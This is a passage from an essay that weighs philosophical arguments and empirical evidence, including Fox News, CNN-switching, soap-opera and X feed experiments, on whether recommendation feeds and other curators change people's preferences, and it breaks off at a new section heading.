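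The theory doesn't show that the feed's influence is harmless, either. Ruth now picks the cookery course over the concert tickets, and people worry about that change whatever explains it. The theory also allows for experience that leaves a person worse off. In Stigler and Becker's example, each use of heroin makes later euphoria harder to produce, so a user may take more and enjoy it less. A critic could say that a feed affects its users in the same way, or that it gives them false beliefs, without saying that their tastes have changed.

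Evidence can't easily decide between the two accounts. Hodgson (2003), in *The Hidden Persuaders*, argues that any behavior can be made to fit fixed tastes by adding another variable, so Galbraith was wrong to think that the existence of advertising refutes fixed tastes. But he finds it odd that a person's tastes should already cover inventions that don't exist yet. Stigler and Becker reasonably answer that the fixed tastes are for general things like distinction or music appreciation, so no one needs a separate taste for sourdough videos. Hodgson's stronger objection is that learning also changes how people judge things, and it is strange to say that someone whose standards have changed has only become more efficient at meeting her old ones.

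He thinks both sides paid too much attention to advertisers. In his view, everyday institutions shape people more deeply than advertisers do, by giving them habits that nobody designed. If he is right, an operator could unintentionally change Ruth's tastes by becoming part of her evenings.

Some economists keep a version of Galbraith's complaint without saying that advertising creates wants. *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (2024) quotes him and then treats manipulative advertising as making people's choices differ from their preferences. This account fits a shopper who regrets buying the cream, but not Ruth in June, who chooses exactly what she now prefers.

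### Whether an induced desire is a person's own

Philosophers took up the dispute in the 1980s as a question about autonomy, roughly whether people run their own lives. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, began from Hayek's point that a desire can come from the culture and still be a person's own. Following Frankfurt, he held that a desire is someone's own if she accepts it on reflection. He argued that a kleptomaniac may disown the urge to steal, but most people accept the desires they get from advertisements. As evidence, he said that he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse".

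He also denied that advertisers control anyone. He argued that someone controls a person's action only if they intend it, bring it about through that intention, and mean to secure every condition it requires. A brainwasher does all this, but a teacher leaves much to the pupil's own interests, and an advertiser relies on desires the customer already has, such as the wish to look young. By this standard, a feed doesn't control Ruth either, because its operator wants her to keep watching and probably doesn't care whether she cooks.

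Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, thought Arrington's standard far too low. He imagined an evil genius who puts electrodes in a man's brain and makes him dance a jig by linking dancing to the man's existing desire for power. The genius did not supply that desire, so by Arrington's test he isn't in control. Crisp proposed instead that one person controls another by causing her to act for reasons she could not accept as good. A victim of brainwashing, unlike a student, could not go on holding her beliefs after learning where they came from.

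Crisp also rejected the evidence from repeat purchases, since a customer may keep coming back because the advertising worked. The same objection applies to return visits and watch time. As with the full hospital beds in Galbraith's example, the supplier may have created the demand that seems to justify the supply.

Crisp himself concluded that all persuasive advertising is wrong, because people have a strong desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, notes that Crisp's clearest case was a hoax. It involved a New Jersey cinema said to have sold more ice cream after flashing hidden messages on the screen. Aylsworth also thinks that Crisp's argument would condemn too much, including a hypnotist who uses a smoker's unconscious fears to help her quit at her own request.

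Aylsworth prefers to ask whether the person would have resisted the way her desire developed if she had paid attention to it and thought about it with minimal rationality and no self-deception. He applies this test to two invented social media users. One site plays on Maya's unconscious fears to sell her things she doesn't need. Ricardo has told another site, which asked, that he wants to read a wide range of views. When he sticks to a few partisan outlets, the site nudges him toward others by hinting that well-read people are sexier. Both sites manipulate their users, but Maya would reject the manipulation if she understood it, and Ricardo might not. Aylsworth adds that most manipulative advertising would still fail the test, since few people want strangers to plant desires in them for profit.

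This is more useful than asking Ruth whether she likes her feed, because the question is about how she came to like it. But she can't answer that question unless she knows how the feed influenced her. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) makes this point about advertising in AI systems, where users can't discount an influence they can't perceive.

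The philosopher Richard Lippke raised a harder problem, which Aylsworth discusses. Advertising may teach people to approve of a life of buying things, and they will then approve of the desires it gives them. A feed could do the same if it shaped Ruth's idea of a well-spent evening along with her taste for cooking. She would look back on the process and find nothing to object to, and an outsider would have to ask where she got her standard.

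## Whether influence is inevitable because no arrangement is neutral

A defender of feeds can try to avoid the question of where Ruth got her standards by pointing out that something would have influenced her anyway. On this view, the fact that her feed influenced her is no objection to it.

The best-known version of the inevitability argument is about school lunches. It comes from *Nudge* (2008), in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend new ways for governments and firms to present choices.

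### Carolyn's cafeterias

Carolyn, an invented character, runs the food service for hundreds of schools. Without changing the menu, she puts desserts first in some schools and last in others, and places French fries at eye level in some and carrot sticks in others. She finds she can raise or lower consumption of many foods by as much as 25%. Her friends suggest that she could arrange the food to make the children best off, put it in random order, try to get the children to pick what they would choose on their own, favor the suppliers who pay the largest bribes, or maximize profits.

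Arranging the food at random would leave children at some schools with less healthy diets than children at others. Matching what the children would choose on their own is hard because their choices depend on the layout. Suppose 50 of 100 children take an apple when the apples come first, and 40 do when the apples come last. There is no figure for how many would take one if the food had no order, because it always has one. YouTube's claim that it just asks people what they like to watch has the same problem.

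The argument then runs:

1. Carolyn has to put the food in some order.
2. Every order influences what the children eat.
3. So she can't avoid influencing them.
4. So nobody can object to a layout merely because it influences them.

Thaler and Sunstein also conclude that she should pick the layout that makes the children better off. Thaler (2008) said in *Libertarian Paternalism*, a talk to a group that included Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, "Given that we can't avoid meddling, let's meddle in a good way." More recently, Sunstein applied the point to the internet in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*: "No website lacks a design."

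### Which kind of influence nobody can avoid

The argument looks stronger than it is when people use one word for several things. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, separate three of them:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice environment | The setting in which someone chooses, whether or not anyone planned it | The desserts are by the door because the fridge is there |
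| Choice architecture | A setting that someone deliberately changed, knowing how the change would affect behavior | Carolyn moves the desserts to the door to sell more of them |
| Nudge | Choice architecture that is easy to resist and makes people better off by their own lights | Carolyn puts fruit at eye level for customers who want to eat better |

Only the choice environment is always unavoidable. A manager can leave the desserts by the fridge without thinking about who will eat them.

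Other writers define "choice architecture" and "nudge" differently. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, use "choice architecture" for any setting in which people choose, which makes it unavoidable, and reserve "nudge" for deliberate interventions. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, defines a nudge as a feature of a situation, so a nudge needs no designer. Even if nudges in Parmer's sense are everywhere, it does not follow that anyone had to plan them.

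A hobbyist who lists posts newest first because that is easiest to program has made a choice environment, whereas a company that tests twenty rankings and keeps the one with the longest watch time has made choice architecture. Both feeds influence their users, but the influence of the hobbyist's feed doesn't show that the company had to run its tests.

### Influence by accident and by design

Critics of nudging mostly accept that people can't escape the influence of their surroundings, but they object to other people using that influence. *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes a 2010 essay in which Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch grant that an unplanned layout can distort a decision as much as a planned one. But they write that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another".

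They compare a seat-belt law with an imaginary subliminal message on television that makes people brush their teeth. A driver who resents the law still knows what it requires and decides to obey. The viewer brushes his teeth without considering any reasons, so the message may threaten his control over his own thinking more than a fine would. According to Ivanković and Moles, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff made a related objection in 2012, arguing that a government can avoid a morally suspect relationship with its citizens by declining to steer them in this way.

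Suppose a bread video is at the top of Ruth's newest-first feed on Monday because a friend has just finished baking. On Tuesday she switches to a ranked feed, and a bread video is at the top again because the operator has found that bread videos keep people like her watching. The two screens look the same, but according to the critics, only Tuesday's puts her under someone else's will. Schmidt raises the further worry that citizens may struggle to keep such inconspicuous power under democratic control. Users of a feed whose weights are secret have a similar problem.

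Hausman and Welch also concede that shaping choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it. Much therefore depends on how often designers can avoid it. Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, thinks this is sometimes quite easy. For example, a town could choose a park's design by cost and beauty alone, even though a Zen garden may encourage meditation and an open lawn may encourage sport.

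Grill concedes this to the critics but denies that it matters. He sees nothing wrong with a park designer picking yellow garbage cans so that people will litter less. He concludes that no artificial setting is morally neutral, and that leaving one unchanged needs as much justification as changing it, at least when the change would cost nothing.

His examples show that merely intending to influence someone isn't wrong. But they are easy cases, since most visitors want a clean park anyway. Hausman and Welch worry about designers who exploit inattention to get people to choose what they don't judge best. A feed that keeps Ruth up until two when she meant to stop at eleven is closer to what concerns them.

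### What Carolyn knows and Bill doesn't

Ivanković and Moles answer the critics by asking what the designer can predict. In their version, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can predict what her customers will take under every layout she could choose, including the one already in place. A customer who has read about healthy-eating layouts accuses her of manipulating him. She replies that she had to pick some layout and knew roughly how each would affect what people took, so she would have been steering them whichever she picked.

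Naïve Bill can't give that answer. After a week at Heuristics School, he knows the effect of exactly one layout. If he uses it, his customers can fairly complain that he steered them when he could have avoided it. With any other layout, he would have had no idea what they would take.

Both managers can move the trays, but controlling what people eat also takes knowledge:

1. A manager controls a layout's effects if she can choose the layout and predict what it will do.
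2. Carolyn can predict the effects of every option, including doing nothing.
3. So she controls the effects whatever she does.
4. So it makes little moral difference whether she picks a designed layout or an untouched one.

Ivanković and Moles illustrate the last step with a story. The customer organizes a protest, and Carolyn loses her job. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behavior, happen to put the food in nearly the same order. Then James, who is as expert as Carolyn, arrives, sees what the layout will do, and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles think the customer has just as much to complain about under James as he had under Carolyn.

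Carolyn needs only a fairly good idea of how a layout will shift her customers' choices as a group. Casino designers can arrange a casino so that most gamblers lose money, even if the designers don't know whether a particular gambler will pull the lever. Someone choosing between very few options needs little expertise. For example, a prison warden who has only red and green paint, and good evidence that red rouses prisoners and green calms them, controls how the walls affect the prisoners.

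Their view of Bridget, who can predict the effects of some layouts but not others, is harder to accept. They treat control as a threshold, so she falls on the same side as Bill. But if she could predict the effects of nine layouts out of ten, she could avoid steering people only by choosing the tenth, and having that option seems a poor reason to blame her for using what she knows. They qualify this by adding that avoiding control matters less the more good layouts she would have to give up.

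James's case also has a weak point, because he only foresees what Carolyn intended. Ivanković and Moles argue that foreseeing a result is closer to intending it when the result is nearly certain. They cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged foreseen harm like intended harm, though they admit that the experiments usually found no such pattern for benefits. Their argument is better supported by their example of a dish with added iron, which is good for most customers but dangerous for those with a rare disease that makes iron build up in the body. A manager who knows this and leaves the dish in the most prominent spot can't excuse herself by saying her predecessor put it there.

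Customers can't fully protect themselves by thinking harder, because nobody has enough attention to examine every setting. Jeff, a high school senior, reads Carolyn's posters about how layouts influence people, and for a while he chooses carefully. Then exams take up his attention and he stops noticing them. Likewise, someone who gets 400 videos a day can't stop to ask why each one came next.

A school could also get rid of the expert, by hiring people who know nothing about behavior or by choosing the layout at random. Ivanković and Moles concede that this sometimes works. But a manager who randomizes will want to exclude layouts that would hurt someone, so she will again be choosing layouts by their effects.

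Even if all this is right, it doesn't settle which layout Carolyn should use. The layout that earns her the largest bribes passes the test as easily as the healthiest one, because the test removes only the objection to her arranging things at all. Ivanković and Moles want people to argue instead about what an arrangement promotes. Parmer describes one problem to look for, designers who exploit sensible habits of choice for their own ends. For example, taking the first acceptable option is a reasonable way to pick lunch or a video, but it lets whoever sets the order decide which acceptable option people choose.

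### Why newest first is not neutral

Critics of ranked feeds often propose going back to a chronological feed, as if that would leave users alone. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, explain why it wouldn't. Listing posts newest first rewards accounts that post often and gives no defense against spam. It can also show a higher proportion of borderline posts than a more sophisticated ranking would. The first effect is simple arithmetic:

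share of the feed = posts by one account / posts by all the accounts a user follows

If Ruth follows nine accounts that post once a day and a tenth that posts 31 times, the tenth supplies 31 of her 40 daily posts, or about 78%. She chose to follow all ten but never chose that proportion. If her feed shows the newest posts first and she checks it at ten in the evening, a friend's post from breakfast will be near the bottom. Once people who want attention understand this ordering, they can post more often and later in the day.

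Someone also has to decide what goes into the list. On Facebook, the list could include posts from groups the user has joined, or posts that friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item would be useless. Facebook offers a tab that sorts posts newest first, but Meta puts advertisements in it too.

Even if no arrangement is neutral, it doesn't follow that platforms must choose between their default ranked feeds and chronological ones. *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls this a false choice, since a platform could rank for long-term value to users instead.

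A chronological feed has advantages that don't depend on neutrality. Ruth can understand the rule, and she can unfollow the account that posts 31 times a day. Thaler and Sunstein themselves require that people can avoid a nudge with little effort or expense, and Thaler said they were aiming for a one-click opt-out. Layouts can differ in how hard they are to resist even if none of them is neutral. So an operator who picks the layout that users find hardest to leave can't defend that choice by saying some influence was inevitable.

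Ivanković and Moles argue that designed settings are not always more forceful than undesigned ones, because many nudges weaken an existing pull, such as that of a dessert counter on people who want a balanced diet. They are right about nudges, but an operator who tunes a feed for watch time is usually trying to strengthen the pull.

### What operators can predict, and what follows

Large platforms resemble Carolyn more than Bill, at least in what they know about how people use their apps. By the end of 2014, Facebook had run tests that let users turn the ranking off, according to Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback*, which cites a *Washington Post* analysis of leaked documents. Those users spent less time in their feeds and posted less often. Facebook therefore knew something about the effects of the "untouched" feed as well as those of the ranked one.

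Because no ranking is neutral, an operator that can predict each ranking's effects has to choose among them, and users can't fairly complain merely because it considered those effects first. For example, it may rank clickbait lower because it expects people to watch less of it as a result. Pedersen (2022) also supports this in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People’s Choices*, arguing that people who unavoidably contribute to others' choices may consider what they are contributing to, since their own contribution is often theirs to decide. An operator that would rather not help spread dangerous diets is making a decision about its own conduct as well as about what Ruth eats.

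An operator that can predict that its feed will send thousands of teenagers to videos about extreme dieting can't excuse itself by saying that it merely passed on what people posted or what they wanted. Switching to showing the newest posts first wouldn't restore that excuse if the operator could predict the results of that too, because it would then be in James's position.

This conflicts with a view that Keller (2021), in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, describes as popular in debates about regulation, namely that platforms are responsible for what they choose to amplify but not for what their users say. If moral responsibility depends on prediction, an operator can also be responsible for a harmful pattern it foresaw and left alone. It doesn't follow that courts should hold it liable for every post. Stray and colleagues warn that a law treating all distribution as amplification might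 punish platforms merely for failing to suppress something and discourage them from carrying accurate reports about violence or disease.

### Predicting clicks and predicting tastes

Carolyn predicts what people will put on their trays, and a recommender system predicts how they will react to posts. The system's weak predictions about individual users don't relieve its operator of responsibility, because Carolyn can't predict what a particular customer will take either. If each of a million people has a 1% chance of playing a video, the operator doesn't know who will play it but can expect about 10,000 plays, probably within 200 either way if people decide independently.

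Neither number is a forecast of what Ruth will value in June. An operator could predict almost exactly how many cooking videos people like her would watch this week under each of twenty rankings, and still have no idea which ranking would leave them caring about cooking. The operator would then know as much about clicks as Carolyn knows about lunch choices. But it would know less about preferences than Bill knows about lunch choices, since he can at least predict the effect of one layout.

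Records of behavior can also miss changes in people altogether. In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), people who used an engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other political side. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Yet their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from that of people with other feeds. An operator who tracked only those actions would have seen little sign of these changes. The changes were in beliefs about others, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the feed changed what anyone valued.

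The inevitability argument therefore covers less than a defender of feeds needs. Ivanković and Moles's version applies only to effects that the designer can predict under every option, and operators have not shown that they can predict preference shifts under every option. The critics' objection also weakens, because an operator who doesn't know how a ranking affects Ruth's tastes is hardly imposing its will on her. Such an operator is more like the cafeteria staff who reproduced Carolyn's layout by accident.

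But the staff had no reason to suspect that the layout mattered. Grill observes that a designer's problem changes once she knows that knowledge about behavior exists, even if she doesn't have it yet. An operator who has reason to think that a feed may change what people value, and doesn't check, has also made a decision. Users could object to that decision as they would to a company's decision to sell a new food additive without testing it.

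A platform could check by running the long experiments that KGI recommends, in which it exempts some users from design changes for at least 12 months and publishes the results. If it surveyed both groups before and after, it would also learn something about how the new design affected preferences. As it learned more, it would move closer to Carolyn's position on preferences too, and would find it harder to say it hadn't known.

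## How much old and new curators have been shown to change people

Experiments can test the claim that feeds change people no more than cable news or school did. Economists and political scientists have measured how television and textbooks change people, and more recently they have run trials on feeds that millions of people use. Nearly all of this research concerns politics or family life, so it is better evidence about beliefs and votes than about whether an app could turn Ruth into a cook.

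### Fox News, town by town

Conservatives are more likely to watch Fox News, so a survey comparing its viewers with everyone else would mostly measure that preference rather than the channel's influence. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) avoided this problem by using differences in which towns had the channel. After Fox News launched in October 1996, it had to persuade cable companies one at a time to carry it, often in place of an existing channel. By November 2000, about 20% of towns had it, and neighboring towns often differed in access only because their cable companies had made deals at different times.

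DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns with and without Fox News. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with the channel. Those towns had not been moving toward the Republicans any faster before the channel existed, so the channel was probably the cause.

Half a percentage point sounds negligible, but most people in those towns didn't watch Fox News. To estimate its effect on those who did, the two economists calculated a persuasion rate, which is roughly:

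persuasion rate = extra Republican votes / viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate how many of the channel's viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican were persuaded to do so. Their estimate depends on who counts as a viewer. Counting everyone who remembered watching in the past week, they put the rate at 3% to 8%. Counting only people whose viewing diaries included at least one full half hour, they put it at 11% to 28%. The stricter definition gives a higher rate because it divides the same number of votes among fewer viewers. For example, if the channel adds 50 Republican votes in a town where 1,000 of its viewers would not otherwise have voted Republican, it has persuaded 5% of them. If a stricter definition leaves only 250 such viewers, the rate is 20%. Ozzie Gooen's argument that recommenders change people by sending them to other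 media depends on a rate of this kind.

The effect had not shrunk by 2004, as it should have if voters had only needed time to notice the channel's slant. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed its rough size with new data and found that it grew between 2000 and 2008, as Fox News gained viewers and became more conservative. The channel also had an effect inside the Republican Party. In *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, Li and Martin (2025) found that exposure to Fox News did not noticeably enlarge the early rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that began in 2009, but later raised its candidates' fundraising and share of the primary vote.

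These results measure votes, so they don't show how voters changed. Fox News raised turnout, especially in more Democratic districts, so some of the gain came from conservatives who already preferred the Republican but wouldn't otherwise have voted. DellaVigna and Kaplan also found a gain of 0.7 percentage points in Senate races, most of which the channel barely covered, and they infer a general shift in ideology. They may be right, but someone who came out to vote for George W. Bush could also have voted for the Republican Senate candidate.

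### Fox viewers who watched CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied individual viewers instead of towns. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they said they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC, then asked who would watch CNN for money. They ended up with 763 people, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. They paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN during September 2020, and did not pay the other 459 to change their habits.

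Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and correctly answered an average of 12.4 of 15 quiz questions about the programs. Three days after the payments stopped, they were less likely than the unpaid group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent mail-in ballots, and more likely to support voting by mail and to see Covid-19 as an important threat. They rated Donald Trump 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly people feel toward a politician. They were also more doubtful, by 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average), that Fox News would report it if Trump did something bad.

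The participants' attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on voting. Participants had mostly learned new facts and changed their minds about which issues mattered that month. If Ruth had changed in the same way, she would have learned that home cooking is cheap but not come to love it.

Two months later, most of these viewers had gone back to their old opinions and to Fox News, which they used to watch for 14 hours a week. Broockman and Kalla argue that partisan coverage keeps replenishing its viewers' beliefs. If so, the fading of CNN's influence is partly evidence of how much influence Fox News still had, and not simply evidence that media effects wear off.

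### Soap operas, textbooks and campaign advertisements

Brazilian soap operas used to show families much smaller than real ones, and one network, Globo, made nearly all of them. Its signal reached different parts of the country at different times, so La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea could compare women who received it with women who could not yet receive it in *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012). A 2008 version of the study used census data from 1970 to 1991. Women in areas with Globo had significantly lower fertility. The difference was largest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that couples stopped having children earlier rather than starting later.

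La Ferrara and colleagues looked at what the soap operas contained and what parents named their children, and concluded that the programs themselves had influenced people's choices, beyond any effect of television giving couples something else to do in the evening. Of the older curators here, Globo comes closest to having caused a preference shift, because the number of children people want is near the center of what they value. But we can't tell from birth records whether a woman used to want five children and came to want two, or had always wanted two and learned from the soap operas that stopping there was respectable.

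Schools have also changed what people say they believe. China introduced new textbooks province by province between 2004 and 2010, with the stated aim of shaping young people's ideology. Students of similar age therefore studied different books depending on where they grew up. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used this difference to separate the effect of the books from other changes in the country. In a survey of about 2,000 students at Peking University, those who had studied the new curriculum trusted government officials more and were more skeptical of free markets. Their views on democracy and political participation also differed.

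The evidence on the students' behavior was mixed. Students who had prepared for entrance exams based on the new material may also have learned which answers the government wanted, and a survey at an elite university can't fully distinguish students who believed an answer from those who had only learned it. Still, the people who designed the schooling knew what they wanted pupils to think, had years to teach it, and often succeeded.

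Advertisers can find it harder to change people's behavior. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million social media campaign during the 2020 US election. For eight months, the campaign showed advertisements against Trump and for Joe Biden to persuadable voters in five closely contested states. On average, the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, though effects differed between groups of voters. The campaign could still have changed whom some people voted for, which turnout records don't include. Hayek would not have been surprised that one advertiser had so little measurable effect when it was competing with every other message in an election year.

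### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on feeds. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one. Without X's involvement, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. About 76% of them were already using the ranked feed, the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

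In the end, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The design amounts to two experiments. Among 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the ranking with those who stayed put. Among 3,759 who began on the ranked feed, they compared those who left it with those who stayed. In standard deviations, the changes were:

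| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

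All the effects of switching the ranking on were statistically significant except the one on partisanship, which was zero. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects.

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people who began on the chronological feed, about 20% of those who stayed on it thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 33% among those who stayed and 41% among those who switched.

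The direction of the change fits what people saw in the ranked feed. Compared with the chronological feed, posts that the researchers classified as conservative were about 20% more common, posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common. The change in attitudes seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

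As with the paid CNN viewers, people's opinions about current events changed but their party loyalties didn't. Policy priorities are closer to preferences, since they reflect what a person thinks matters most. But a user may rank crime higher only because her feed has led her to believe there is more of it.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

Removing the ranking did not make people less conservative, although that might be expected if the ranking makes them more so. The group in which this effect could have appeared was three times as large, so its absence is unlikely to be due to chance.

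Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Suppose Ruth follows 20 accounts, none of them about food. The ranked feed shows her posts from cooks she has never heard of, and she follows five of them. If she then goes back to the chronological feed, she will still see posts from those five cooks, even though the software no longer selects anything for her, because they are now among the 25 accounts she follows.

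The data fit this explanation. Among people who began on the chronological feed, nearly 12% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed. The researchers also reconstructed the chronological feed each person would have seen after the seven weeks. It contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had used the ranked feed. People who left the ranked feed didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

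But the explanation combines results from people who turned the ranking on with results from other people who turned it off. Nobody in the experiment switched feeds and then switched back, and the two groups differed from the start. Users who had opted out of the default feed were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got much the same results, but they concede that a person who wants control over her feed may also react to it differently.

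It's also unclear how much of the lasting effect is a change in the person, since a list of followed accounts is a setting in an app. If Ruth unfollowed the five cooks, she might go on caring about food or forget about it in a week, and this experiment can't distinguish the two. A defender could add that a magazine subscription works the same way, because someone who subscribes on a friend's advice will keep getting the magazine long after the friend has moved away.

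The asymmetry changes how much we can conclude from older experiments. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, those users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change. This result can show only that removing a ranking makes little difference to people who have already used it for years, though when it came out in 2023 it looked like strong evidence that ranking has little political effect. The experiment couldn't test whether the ranked feeds had influenced those users before it began.

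This makes the Meta result less informative, but it doesn't show that Facebook's ranking had a political effect. It may have had none, since Facebook's content and owner differ from X's. To find out, researchers would need people who had never used the ranked feed, and such people are now hard to find on most platforms.

### Other experiments on feeds

In experiments, YouTube's recommendations have affected what people watch much more than what they think. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a copy of the site with real videos and recommendations, then altered the recommendations. Across three experiments, 7,851 people each started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and chose from four more after each one, watching up to five in one sitting. Some were offered mostly videos from the same side as the one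 they had just watched, and others were offered an even mix.

The recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but people's attitudes barely changed between a survey a week before they watched and another afterward. This is good evidence against the idea that a few slanted recommendations will radicalize an ordinary viewer. It is weaker evidence about someone who watches for two hours every night, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people.

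In an experiment on Facebook, Levy, an economist then at Yale, randomly varied which news outlets people saw in their feeds. This substantially changed the slant of the news sites they visited. Seeing news from the other side also made people less hostile to the opposing party, but it didn't change their political opinions.

A 2025 experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues also changed hostility toward political opponents. They used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X, moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility between parties up or down. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this affected how users felt about the other party, but switching X's actual ranking on or off did not. The two results are compatible because Piccardi and colleagues picked out the posts most likely to affect such feelings, whereas X's ranking changed many things at once.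 Piccardi's experiment therefore shows what a ranking could do if someone tuned it for that purpose.

In an experiment with ranked news items, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found about 20% more clicks on extreme content. People with extreme views engage more actively, so a ranking that rewards active engagement moves the items they like up the list. Moderate readers then click on those items more because they are at the top, possibly without any change in their political views.

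### What a feed shows is not what it does

Other recent studies measure what feeds contain, but news reports often make it sound as if the studies measured an effect on users. In September and October 2024, Ziv Epstein and colleagues had 715 American users of X install a browser extension that recorded their feeds. They also surveyed them about 19 basic values, including tolerance and hedonism. According to Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), X was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's stated values than posts that matched them.

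Replies seem to be part of the reason. They made up only 6.8% of the interactions, according to Gault (2026) in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. But people often replied to posts that went against their values, and Epstein thinks the software learns more from a reply than from more common reactions. The study was observational, so it can't confirm that explanation, and it didn't test whether anyone's values had changed.

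If anything, the mismatch slightly favors the defender. If the ranking had been pulling users' values toward the posts it promoted, the two should have come to resemble each other, but they clashed. Epstein and colleagues measured values only once, however, so the clash may have been greater a year earlier. Their description of the feed may also be out of date. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had since adjusted its ranking and cut such posts about tenfold.

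Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that, compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's ranking promoted emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, which users said made them feel worse. That is a good reason to object to a feed, but feeling worse after reading a post is different from a change in values.

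### Why the numbers don't share a scale

It would be convenient to put all these effects in one column and see whether the feeds come out lower. The trouble starts with what each group of researchers compared:

| Influence | Compared with | Length of exposure | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News on local cable | No Fox News on local cable | Up to four years | Votes and turnout |
| CNN | The viewer's usual Fox News | Four weeks | Beliefs, priorities, ratings of politicians |
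| Globo's soap operas | No Globo signal | Years | Births |
| New Chinese textbooks | The old textbooks | A school curriculum | Stated political attitudes |
| X's ranked feed | X's chronological feed | Seven weeks | Attitudes, priorities, accounts followed |
| Slanted video recommendations | Balanced recommendations | One sitting | Viewing and attitudes |

DellaVigna and Kaplan compared having Fox News with not having it. Gauthier and colleagues compared two ways of ordering posts for people who used X in both cases. The equivalent television experiment would leave Fox News on the air and change which programs it showed at eight o'clock. So the figure for Fox News includes everything the channel does, while the figure for X leaves out most of what X might do to a person. Experiments in which people give up a platform are a closer match to the Fox News study. Gauthier and colleagues note that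 quitting Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 study.

Effects measured in standard deviations are also hard to compare across studies, because a standard deviation depends on how much the people in a study differ from one another. If opinions of a politician have a standard deviation of 30 points, a 3-point fall is 0.10 standard deviations. In a group of like-minded viewers with a standard deviation of 15, the same fall is 0.20. The 0.20 from the CNN experiment comes from a single question put to committed conservatives, while the 0.12 from X combines many questions put to users of all parties, so we can't tell from those two numbers which influence was stronger.

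The persuasion rate gives a slightly fairer comparison. For a yes-or-no opinion, it works out as

persuasion rate = (share with the opinion after exposure − share without exposure) / share who would not otherwise hold it

Gauthier and colleagues' figures give 5.5 / 80.4, or about 7%, for the belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable, and 7.4 / 66.6, or about 11%, for negative views of Zelensky. Both are within the range that DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated for Fox News. But these are two of the opinions that moved most clearly, and the same calculation for partisanship would give roughly zero. Survey answers are also easier to change than votes.

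### What short trials miss

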